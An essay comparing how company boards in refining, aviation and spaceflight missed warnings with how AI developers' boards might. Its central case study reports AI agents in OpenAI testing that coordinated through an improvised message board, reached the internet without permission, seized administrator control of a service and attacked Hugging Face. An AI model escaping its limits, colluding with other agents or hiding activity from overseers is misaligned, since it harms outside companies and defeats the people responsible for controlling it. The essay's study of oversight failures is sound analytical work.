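# How far high-hazard industry board failures transfer to AI developers

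## How boards learn of danger and how to test the comparison

In high-hazard industries, such as oil refining, mining, aviation and nuclear power, one failure can kill many people. After the worst accidents in these industries, inquiries have often concluded that the company's board of directors did not know how dangerous the operation had become. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also have boards. In October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* noted that the company has warned its AI could one day kill up to 8 billion people. Whether the board of such a company would hear about a growing danger any sooner than the boards of refiners and mine owners did depends first on how information reaches a board.

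### What reaches a board

A board of directors supervises the people who run a company. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the strategy and the largest spending decisions, and oversees how the company handles its risks. In most companies, the shareholders elect the directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

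Executive directors also work as managers in the company. The other directors, called non-executive directors, usually form the majority on the boards of large companies. The only executive on OpenAI's board is its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that tracks the promises OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025.

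Non-executives tend to have other jobs. The Standard reported that the two members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Directors like these typically meet a handful of times a year to hear presentations from managers, who also write the papers that directors read beforehand. Good directors ask for more information, but it is hard to ask about a corroded pipe or a worrying test result that nobody has mentioned.

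Committees, internal audit and external audit each make a board slightly less dependent on managers for information. A board committee consists of a few directors who examine one subject, such as accounts, pay or safety, in more depth than the full board has time for, though most of what they read still comes from managers. Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company follows its own procedures. They normally report to the board's audit committee as well as to management, so they can tell directors about a finding that the manager concerned would rather have kept quiet. How much they add depends on what they examine, and an audit of expense claims will not reveal a safety problem. External auditors work for an outside accounting firm and give an opinion on the financial statements. They are more independent than internal auditors, but their job is narrower, and sound accounts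 do not show that a plant is safe. OpenAI agreed in its restructuring to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors, but Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee exists.

Two safety bodies at AI developers have attracted most of the attention. The OpenAI Foundation gives its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) responsibility for safety and security practices across OpenAI. The SSC can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, under terms set out in Delaware News (2025). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is an independent body of five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They can elect and remove a majority of its directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly,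 as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out.

The SSC ought to receive warnings itself, whereas Anthropic's trust chooses most of the people who ought to receive them. Anthropic's closer counterpart to the SSC is the committee that includes Narasimhan and Liddell.

### Three meanings of "the board did not know"

When an inquiry reports that a board was uninformed, it may have found any of three failures. The warning may never have reached the board, for example because a manager read an engineer's written warning and didn't pass it on. The directors may have received the warning but failed to understand it, because it was technical or because it was in a table with forty other items. Or they may have understood it and done nothing, in which case calling them uninformed is too lenient.

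A board may not receive warnings, may not understand them, or may not act on them, and each failure needs a different remedy. A board that gets no warnings needs an independent channel that brings it safety information without going through the managers concerned. An extra channel does little for directors who cannot interpret what they already receive; they need expertise, time, or a plainer report. If directors understood a warning and did not act, the problem is their incentives or their power, and more information will not fix it. The three failures also leave different evidence. An investigator may find a warning in the company's records that is missing from the board papers, a warning in the board papers that prompted no question in the minutes, or minutes that record a discussion but no decision.

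It is sometimes unclear whether anyone warned the board. For example, a board pack might list a leak under routine maintenance. A sensible test is whether a careful director could have worked out the danger from the pack. If not, the case counts as one in which nobody sent a warning.

A mislabelled hazard contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, although the people who misread it were not board members. The forum post *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* reproduces a summary of a book by Weick and Sutcliffe, who study organizations that rarely fail. In their account, people at NASA played down the damage to the shuttle because they classed it as a "tile problem", a maintenance matter. Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima accident seems instead to have known of dangers and not acted on them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues,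 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara that found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" there, and critical safety issues that persisted despite formal compliance.

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how hard it can be to distinguish the three failures. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May but had not understood what this meant. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". That advice could have been a second misreading or a decision to continue despite a known danger. Both episodes took place below board level. It is not public whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier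 containment failures, so outsiders cannot know which of the three failures, if any, applies to the committee.

### When a mechanism transfers

A mechanism behind board failures in high-hazard industries transfers if the conditions that produce it are present at AI developers, whether or not the companies look alike. Unlike a refinery, an AI laboratory has no pressure vessels or night shift watching gauges, and the first people to notice trouble are likely to be researchers. Asking about causes is more useful than listing likenesses and differences, which can easily stall the debate.

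To apply the test, an analyst states the mechanism as a chain of cause and effect and lists the conditions each link needs. The analyst next looks for those conditions at AI developers, and then for anything there that would break the chain.

Non-executive directors, for example, depend on managers' accounts of risks. They have neither the time nor the staff to check these accounts, so they do not learn what managers leave out. This failure requires that directors work part-time, have no staff of their own, and get their briefings from management.

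The SSC meets the condition about time, since Not For Private Gain describes its members as part-time. The group also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, which is weaker than evidence that it has none. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) stated that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, but this predates the restructuring and the practice may have changed since.

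Two things could make the committee less dependent on what management chooses to report. First, the 2024 update also promised it regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams. This contact is an independent channel if those staff can speak without their managers in the room, but it is another management briefing if managers choose who attends and what they present. Second, the committee makes its own requests. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions.

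Expertise is of limited help here because even an expert can't interpret a warning that never arrives. Kolter was head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University when he took the post, and Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation added to the committee in September 2026, once led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Both are well placed to understand the warnings that do reach them.

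On the public evidence, this mechanism does transfer, although one condition is unconfirmed and outsiders cannot measure two factors that work against it. This is a judgement about what could happen at OpenAI, and it does not show that anyone has kept information from the SSC.

The conditions in this example are very common. A biscuit manufacturer with part-time directors who rely on managers' briefings would also pass the transfer test. It differs from a refiner or an AI developer in the harm that can follow when directors miss something, which the test does not measure. The test can show that a board is liable to be uninformed. Whether an uninformed board leads to a catastrophe depends on the hazard, and the size of the hazard from AI is disputed.

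### What earlier comparisons have claimed

Most published work comparing AI with nuclear technology is about governments. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorted them into four areas: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the work on domestic regulation comes close to what company boards do. Researchers in this area study nuclear power alongside aviation, medicines and finance. They want developers to set acceptable levels of risk in advance and build a strong safety culture, and some would require developers to show that risks stay below those levels. They also want systems for reporting accidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). Hatz calls this part of the literature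 "quite optimistic".

Hatz collects the familiar objections to the nuclear analogy. AI is software, which is hard to detect and inspect. It has uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, and it changes fast. There is also no agreement about its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy do not require the two fields to be alike. People can use it to find concepts, to make an ambitious proposal respectable enough to discuss, or to learn that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

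This is a good defence of those uses, but it does not support a claim about causes. To say that AI developers' boards will lose warnings as refiners' boards did is to make a prediction, which requires the relevant conditions to hold in both places. For either kind of argument, Hatz cautions that AI is changing so quickly that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers have finished studying it.

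Kierans and colleagues, who write about legal liability, find three camps on how closely AI should follow older industries. Integrationists think the control structures of safety-critical industries can move to AI with minor adjustment. Pluralists, including Kierans and colleagues, would match each legal instrument to the kind of harm it handles best, borrowing from finance for one and from nuclear energy for another. The third camp has tested the older industries' tools on AI. Rismani and colleagues applied hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices to machine-learning systems and found that the methods revealed hazards but needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. That result deserves more weight than the general arguments because it comes from a test, though the test covered engineering methods rather than boards.

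Kierans and colleagues base their nuclear comparison on civilian power stations rather than weapons, which avoids several of the objections that Hatz lists. They warn that dangers could be overlooked, as they were before Fukushima, when developers use AI systems internally, out of regulators' sight. They concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a reactor accident. Their aviation example is the rules for aircraft software, which require thorough documentation and outside validation and, they argue, have not held back innovation.

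Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied industry safety bodies, which operate above the level of individual companies. They drew four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and concluded that such voluntary initiatives can serve an important function for frontier AI.

*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* is the least formal of these works but comes closest to the transfer test. Presented as rough notes from about ten hours of reading, it considers research on organizations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. The original cases were a nuclear power plant, an air traffic control organization and a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier. All of them repeat roughly the same task, and a mistake soon produces an accident. AI research has much slower feedback, so the author expects only some of the habits to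 carry over. Tracking failures and auditing current practice probably would, but concentrating on operations over strategy probably would not. Deferring to whoever knows most is doubtful because the best designers of AI systems may not be the people who think hardest about security. The author suspects that designing new aircraft would be a better comparison than operating them day to day, but had found no research on it.

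### What disaster inquiries cannot show

Inquiries into what directors knew take place only after disasters, such as refinery explosions, so the industrial record cannot show how often equally uninformed boards had no disaster.

Suppose that 10 of 100 companies suffer a disaster, and inquiries find that 9 of those 10 had uninformed boards. If 81 of the other 90 companies also had uninformed boards, the disaster rate was 10% whether or not the board was informed (9 of 90 and 1 of 10). If only 9 of the other 90 had uninformed boards, the disaster rate was 50% for companies with uninformed boards (9 of 18) and about 1% for those with informed boards (1 of 82). The inquiries would report the same finding in both cases, because they give only P(uninformed | disaster), the share of disaster-struck companies whose boards did not know of the danger. A director or regulator wants P(disaster | uninformed),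 the share of companies with uninformed boards that suffer a disaster. Calculating that requires also examining the companies that escaped.

The literature on analogies recognizes a version of this problem. Hatz cites Ord, who points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe, who worry about reasoning from a single case and a biased record. Research on highly reliable organizations has the reverse problem. Researchers chose organizations that had succeeded, so they cannot say how many others with the same habits failed. Combining the two literatures does not correct the problem in either.

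Inquiries are more reliable when they trace how a warning was lost. Investigators with access to the files, as after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, can follow a report from person to person and see where it stopped. One well-documented case is enough to establish that a mechanism exists and what conditions it needed to work, but not how often it causes harm. The transfer test uses the mechanism and its conditions.

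Evidence about AI developers is lopsided in the same way. The Hugging Face attack became public and prompted questions about what the SSC had been told. The two delays the committee requested, which may be examples of oversight working, became known through testimony in a lawsuit. Hindsight is a second limit. An investigator who knows which vessel exploded can pick out the one memo about it from thousands that gave directors no reason to stop.

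## How warnings weaken on the way up

Several managers usually stand between the person who first notices a danger and the board. Each decides what the next one up needs to hear and leaves most things out because there isn't time for everything. A warning can weaken this way without anyone lying or breaking a rule. This is the simplest case of a filtering mechanism, meaning any regular process that weakens, rewords, delays or drops a warning before it reaches the board.

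### What happens at each step

Suppose a technician at a refinery finds that a relief valve, which should open when the pressure gets too high, has stuck twice in a month. She writes that it might not open in an emergency. Her supervisor has seen valves stick before, and this one opened on the third try, so he judges the problem minor and logs it as "valve 12, service due". The plant manager has forty entries like this one and reports them to head office as routine maintenance jobs. The head of the refining division, who covers six plants, reports that maintenance is on schedule. The directors' papers show a green box marked "maintenance" and don't mention the valve.

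The supervisor made the only real mistake when he rewrote a warning about what might happen in an emergency as a job that needed doing. The managers above him summarized what he had written, and they couldn't restore the warning because they had never seen it.

Companies need summaries. If the directors had received every technician's notes, they would have been even less likely to find the valve. But summaries usually keep numbers, costs and dates, and tend to leave out statements about what might happen, which make up most of the early evidence of a rare disaster.

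### The arithmetic of layers

The economists Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy*, and Oliver Williamson, in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, both described this kind of loss in 1967. Williamson argued that firms do not grow without limit because instructions lose accuracy on the way down, information loses accuracy on the way up, and the losses multiply with each layer of management. He called this control loss. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which a story passed from person to person changed drastically within a few retellings.

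If each of *n* layers passes on a share *a* of a warning, *a*ⁿ of it reaches the top. With five layers that each pass on 80%, the share that arrives is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so two-thirds of the warning is lost even though every manager passed on most of what they received. Downs used a harsher example, in which each official passes on half of what he hears. In a hierarchy with seven levels, which has six handovers, less than 2% reaches the top.

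The 80% can mean either the share of the content that survives or the chance that a layer passes on the warning in usable form. The second reading makes it easier to compare routes to the board.

| Route to the board | Chance that the warning arrives |
|---|---|
| One route, five layers at 80% | 33% |
| Two routes of five layers at 80%, sharing their first two layers | 49% |
| Two independent routes, each of five layers at 80% | 55% |
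| One route, five layers at 90% | 59% |
| One route, two layers at 80% | 64% |

Two independent routes give a warning a 55% chance of getting through, because each fails 67% of the time and both fail together 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67). A warning is more likely to get through on a single route with two layers, even compared with a long route on which every manager passes on 90% of warnings instead of 80%. This supports having an independent channel, such as a head of safety who reports directly to a board committee, so that a warning from the safety team has about two layers to cross.

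The 55% figure is too high for most companies, because routes inside one company are rarely independent. Both often start with the same person, and if that person doesn't recognize the problem, neither route carries a warning. People on the second route also consult people on the first. A safety officer who hears about the sticking valve will probably phone the plant, where the supervisor will say it is minor. The second route then repeats the first judgement, and the chance that the warning arrives falls back towards 33%. Staff on both routes also share deadlines, budgets and a chief executive, and security rules may keep the second team from seeing the evidence.

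A second route for warnings can add little when it leads to mostly the same people, as it does with OpenAI's two boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year after restructuring, counts 11 directors on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and all but Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano also sit on the company's board.

The formula is useful as a reminder that small losses multiply and as a way to ask which layer lost the most, but it is too simple to forecast what will happen at a particular company. It assumes that every layer loses the same share of a warning and that every loss is accidental, whereas managers choose what to pass on. Downs expected officials to exaggerate information that makes them look good and play down information that doesn't. A manager who wants money for repairs may even exaggerate a warning.

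### What NASA's senior officials did not hear

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew. Rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). Officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The Marshall officials did not mention the dispute to the people above them who would make the final decision. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, concluded that those people had not known about the objections.

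After going through the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's structure kept people from understanding the danger, even though nobody set out to hide it. She called this structural secrecy. Many readers had instead taken this as a story of managers who knew the risk and gambled. NASA divided the work among specialists, so few people outside the booster group could judge what damage to a seal meant. Before each flight the evidence went through four levels of review, and the presentations got shorter at each level. Senior reviewers mainly wanted to hear what had changed since the previous flight, so once engineers had classed some seal damage as acceptable, they had less reason to bring it up again.

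The evidence was also confusing at the time. Seals came back damaged from one flight and intact from the next, and each safe return made the damage look more normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

If Vaughan is right, more honest managers in the same jobs would probably have lost the same warning. Her account fits the evening before the launch less well. The officials at Marshall knew that engineers had objected and chose not to pass the objection on. They regarded the matter as settled at their level, and NASA's reporting rules partly supported them. A rule is bad if it lets the person who overruled an objection decide whether anyone else hears about it, even if people follow the rule honestly.

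Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, described a similar gap in an appendix to its report. He asked how likely NASA was to lose a shuttle on any one flight and got answers from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers tended to give the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimates were much closer.

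Engineers disagreed about how likely the main engines were to fail. Those at Marshall estimated the chance at 1 in 300 and those at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, while management estimated it at 1 in 100,000.

The managers' figure probably had a separate origin from the engineers' figure, rather than being what was left of it after several layers of summary. Feynman quoted NASA officials who reasoned that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success had to be very close to 1. They were presenting a requirement as an estimate. Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to reassure the government and keep their funding, or that they may have believed the number because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. Only the second explanation involves a warning that failed to reach them. In either case, the people at the top already had a reassuring number, and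 a weak warning from below was unlikely to make them change it.

### Reluctance to pass on bad news

A warning can also get lost at one layer because people there dislike delivering it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested this in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). A student who had come to take part in a study learned of a phone message for another participant who had not yet arrived. The message asked him to call home for news that was good, bad or neutral, depending on the version of the experiment. Students generally passed on the request to call home, but they were more likely to say what kind of news it was when it was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

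The students had not caused the bad news, and they were talking to a stranger who had no power over them. An employee who reports a problem to a manager may have helped to cause it, and the manager may decide the employee's next promotion. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The sample is small, and an employee needed only one such occasion in a whole career to be counted in the 85%.

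People may be less reluctant to report bad news in safety work, because for some of them, such as on-call engineers, it is part of the job. So the experiment makes it plausible that each layer loses something, but it can't supply a value for *a*. It also concerns people who know that the news is bad, whereas the larger problem at OpenAI in 2026 seems to have been that people didn't recognize the danger.

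### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack on August 26, 2026, with a timeline that shows where its staff lost the warning. On May 12, AI agents in training began using an internal OpenAI service as an improvised message board. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In its account of those days, OpenAI did not name the team or describe what it did next.

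On June 27, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability and found that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop, and it continued for another week, until the agents' heavy use crashed the service late on July 4.

On July 5, responders investigated the crash and found evidence that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline that day and had rebuilt it with new restrictions by the end of July 6. But OpenAI wrote that the leaders in charge of its incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' messages mattered. On July 7, OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations.

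The agents were back on the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On July 19, another alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in the same kind of test, and on July 20 they found evidence that their own agents were the intruders. OpenAI told the public on July 21. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, listed among the main findings that OpenAI went a week without knowing about the breach.

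The message board is the clearest example of a lost warning in this timeline. A team saw it in late May, and responders identified it again on June 27. Yet the leaders in charge of incident response did not know it existed on July 5 and 6, when they were dealing with a compromise of the service it ran on. In the terms of the model, OpenAI had two routes for the warning and both failed, probably within a step or two of the bottom.

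OpenAI was quick to report the flaw in the service's software, notifying the company that makes it on July 6. Software companies have a well-established procedure for reporting flaws, so the people who found this one knew whom to tell. It was much less obvious whom to tell about agents cooperating when they were supposed to be isolated.

How the attack was classified may explain part of the difference. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. The change in classification resembles the "tile problem" at NASA. Closing the security hole and restarting the tests was a reasonable response if the July 5 compromise was a security problem. But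 if the models were working together to get around restrictions, they were likely to try again, and they did so within a day of the restart.

OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The concession is fair, and so is the mention of hindsight, since on-call staff handle many alerts that turn out to be harmless. Outsiders can't say how careless the advice of June 27 was without knowing how many similar alerts the staff had seen. The decision to restart on July 7 is harder to defend, because by then responders had found a serious compromise and the company had rebuilt the service only the day before.

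This account relies heavily on what OpenAI has chosen to publish. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the incident, but Forlini reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. Their review therefore did not cover the observation in May, the advice of June 27 or the leaders' misunderstanding on July 5 and 6.

News reports have also described the same facts in stronger terms. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, wrote that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting onto the internet. This is correct in the sense that a team at OpenAI knew, but it doesn't show whether the chief executive or the board did. People also commonly say "the company knew" after industrial accidents, often meaning that one engineer knew.

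California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Ignoring a sign and missing it call for different remedies. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, which would make the lost warnings a problem of incentives. OpenAI's own account is mostly of people who did not understand what they were seeing. Its spokesperson replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same challenge and that the company had made an extensive effort to understand it.

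The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents OpenAI itself reported to the state, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. One allegation is that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

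If staff already knew about dozens of these events in the spring, each new one may have looked routine, as damaged seals did at NASA. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". That is some evidence that staff knew, but OpenAI went back through old training and test records after July and may have found many of the 80 only then. Any that nobody had noticed before then couldn't have made staff complacent in the spring.

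### Whether fewer layers help

One objection to applying the control-loss model to AI developers is that they have few layers of management. An oil company may have a dozen ranks between a plant operator and the board, while a researcher at a young technology company may be two or three steps from the chief executive, whom they can often message directly. If warnings weaken with each handover, AI developers should do better than oil companies.

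The Hugging Face timeline suggests that the first judgement was much worse than the rest. This weakens the objection, which would be a good one if every layer were equally likely to lose a warning. Let *r* be the chance that whoever sees the first sign recognizes it as a warning worth passing on. The chance that it reaches the board is then *r* × *a*ⁿ. If *r* is 20% and each layer passes on 80% of the warnings it receives, about 7% of first signs reach the board of a company with five layers. Cutting the layers to two raises this to 13%, while keeping all five and raising *r* to 60% gives 20%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a flat structure helps little when the people at the bottom do not recognize what they see.

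Events after July 20 also suggest that the upper layers were not the main obstacle. Once OpenAI's staff had identified the scope of the activity, teams from across the company reported regularly to executive leadership, and the public heard about it within two days of the July 19 alert. Information seems to have moved quickly once people agreed on what it meant, and short lines of communication may well have helped.

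Challenger was a different kind of failure. Thiokol's engineers understood the danger and argued against the launch, but the managers above them stopped the warning. A direct line from the engineers to the officials making the decision might have saved the crew. Such a line between OpenAI's research staff and the SSC would probably have carried no warning in May, because nobody had written one yet.

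AI developers therefore need to improve the first judgement at least as much as they need an independent channel. They could write down in advance which kinds of behavior staff must report upwards, so that the decision does not depend on who is on call. OpenAI has said it is developing such triggers. Developers could also have specialists look at strange results before anyone files them as a technical fault. But according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on dangerous capabilities, shortly before the incident. It is unclear whether that team would have understood the message board.

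The timeline shows that having few layers is not enough to protect an AI developer from this mechanism. The mechanism arises when junior staff decide what counts as minor and leaders depend on their judgement, and those conditions existed at OpenAI at least as far up as the heads of incident response. One incident can't show that flat structures never help, since a warning that worked would probably not have become public.

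### What the Safety and Security Committee heard

It is still not public whether the warning got any further. OpenAI's technical report said that the investigation and fixes had been subject to review under its safety governance, which includes the SSC. That statement covers the period after the attack, but the dates that matter are earlier: late May, June 27, and the two days before the restart on July 7. The report's timeline does not mention the SSC, though a list of technical events would not necessarily do so.

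OpenAI's first annual report on its mission would be an obvious place to answer the question. The restructuring agreements require a report every year, and because the restructuring closed in late October 2025, the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the report what steps it took to keep the SSC informed as staff discovered each incident, and what the committee did in response. No copy was easy to find by mid-November, though OpenAI may still have published one.

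The California lawsuit may produce an answer sooner. Xinhua reported that the state has named the SSC's parent body, the OpenAI Foundation, as a defendant alongside the company. The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations. If it proceeds, the state can ask for the committee's papers from May to July, which would show whether anyone mentioned the message board to a director before the tests restarted.

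## How the wrong measures reassure a board

Directors can read a safety report every quarter and still not know how dangerous the operation is if the report measures the wrong thing. In oil refining, the usual mistake was to judge safety by the injury rate, which depends mostly on falls, cuts and vehicle accidents that hurt one person at a time. Process safety, the prevention of rare, large failures such as explosions, depends on things like the condition of pipes and alarms. A manager can lower the injury rate with handrails and seat belts while corroding pipes make an explosion more likely.

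This can happen even if every manager passes on everything they receive. An injury rate is a single number, so it usually reaches the board intact.

### The Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. By 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet high, while the control room display showed 7.9 feet, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Sixteen minutes later the overflow exploded. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet away, and injured another 180 people.

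BP's managers were judging the safety of the whole refinery by its recordable injury rate, which was also misleading. This rate is the number of injuries above a set level of seriousness for every 100 full-time workers in a year. In BP's version, each death counted as one injury. With about 2,600 people on the site, the three deaths of 2004 would have added about 0.12 to the rate, and three fewer broken wrists would have offset that increase. In July 2004, the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining division that the rate was the "best ever".

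Other figures were getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks of hazardous material rose from 399 to 607 a year. The completion rate for process-safety tasks fell from 95% to 79%, and the site's process safety manager noted that it had dropped since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. At the end of 2004, staff had finished only 33% of the tasks from incident investigations. Maintenance spending had risen by a third, which might reassure a board, but much of the increase went on breakdowns.

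Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees at the refinery in late 2004 found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and workers told them that managers worried too much about seat belts. On March 15, 2005, the site's safety plan included a warning that the refinery would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the refinery's head accepted the consultants' findings but told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

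Senior refining executives had heard much of this too. They saw photographs of the dead at a presentation in October 2004 and the consultants' main findings in February 2005. A BP vice-president said that executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but did not, because the injury rate had improved.

The Chemical Safety Board found that the safety reports to BP's top executives and board did not mention the refinery's three major accidents. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, found that BP combined its refineries' figures as it reported them upward, so that those reaching the head of the refining division no longer showed how any single refinery was doing. If five refineries have the same number of leaks, and leaks then double at one and fall by a quarter at the other four, the total doesn't change.

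The Baker Panel also found that BP's directors received more than injury figures. Every year from 1999 to 2005, managers gave a board committee a report that covered process safety, named risks and described what they planned to do about them. But BP had no effective way of telling whether the planned actions worked, and a list of actions can reassure a board as easily as a low injury rate. The panel described a "substantial gulf" between the real state of process safety and the company's perception of it.

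Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" the audits and risk information (Claims Journal, 2007). The evidence suggests that executives and directors failed in different ways. Refining executives received the warnings, and in testimony to the House Committee on Education and Labor's *The BP Texas City Disaster and Worker Safety* (2007) Merritt called the response of managers and executives "too little, too late". The directors probably never got the most telling facts, but they could still have asked for each refinery's figures, especially as British regulators had already criticized BP's approach to major accidents after incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000.

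Like BP, the federal workplace safety regulator relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where many workers got hurt. This habit came partly from Herbert Heinrich, an insurance investigator who estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones. That is reasonable when both have the same cause, as with falls from ladders, but overfilling a tower has different causes from tripping on stairs.

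### Seven years without a lost day

On April 20, 2010, four senior managers from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that Transocean owned and BP had hired. They came partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. That evening the well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 people. The presidential commission on the disaster described the visit in *Deep Water* (2011).

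The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012) that the visitors were looking for the wrong hazards. They took an interest in things like slips and safety harnesses, but did not look closely at how the crew was controlling the well. They toured the drilling cabin while the crew was puzzling over a pressure test that should have warned of the blowout.

The good injury record gave the visitors little reason to ask harder questions, though it did not cause the blowout. Transocean kept using the same measures afterwards. It told shareholders that 2010 had been statistically the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history", although nine of the dead were its employees.

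### What refineries count now

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked the industry to agree on measures of process safety. The American Petroleum Institute published the resulting standard, Recommended Practice 754, in April 2010, the month of the blowout. It sorts events and conditions into four tiers, from serious accidents down to neglected upkeep. The last column of the table lists what an AI developer might count instead.

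| Tier | What a refinery counts | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes of material with serious results, such as a death, a large fire or a release above a set amount | An AI system gets outside its limits and harms people or companies elsewhere |
| 2 | Smaller escapes, such as one that causes a minor injury or a small fire | An AI system gets outside its limits but does little or no harm |
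| 3 | Near misses, such as a tower filled above its safe level or a relief valve that has to open | An AI system tries to get outside its limits and a safeguard stops it |
| 4 | The upkeep of safeguards, such as overdue inspections and unfinished training | Internal work without monitoring, and overdue fixes |

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* explained that Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for public reporting and Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use. Tier 1 events are so rare at any one refinery that a quiet year is weak evidence of safety. Tiers 3 and 4 give the earliest warning, so directors need them more than the publicly reported measures. BP's board adopted several measures of this kind, including fires, leaks and overdue inspections.

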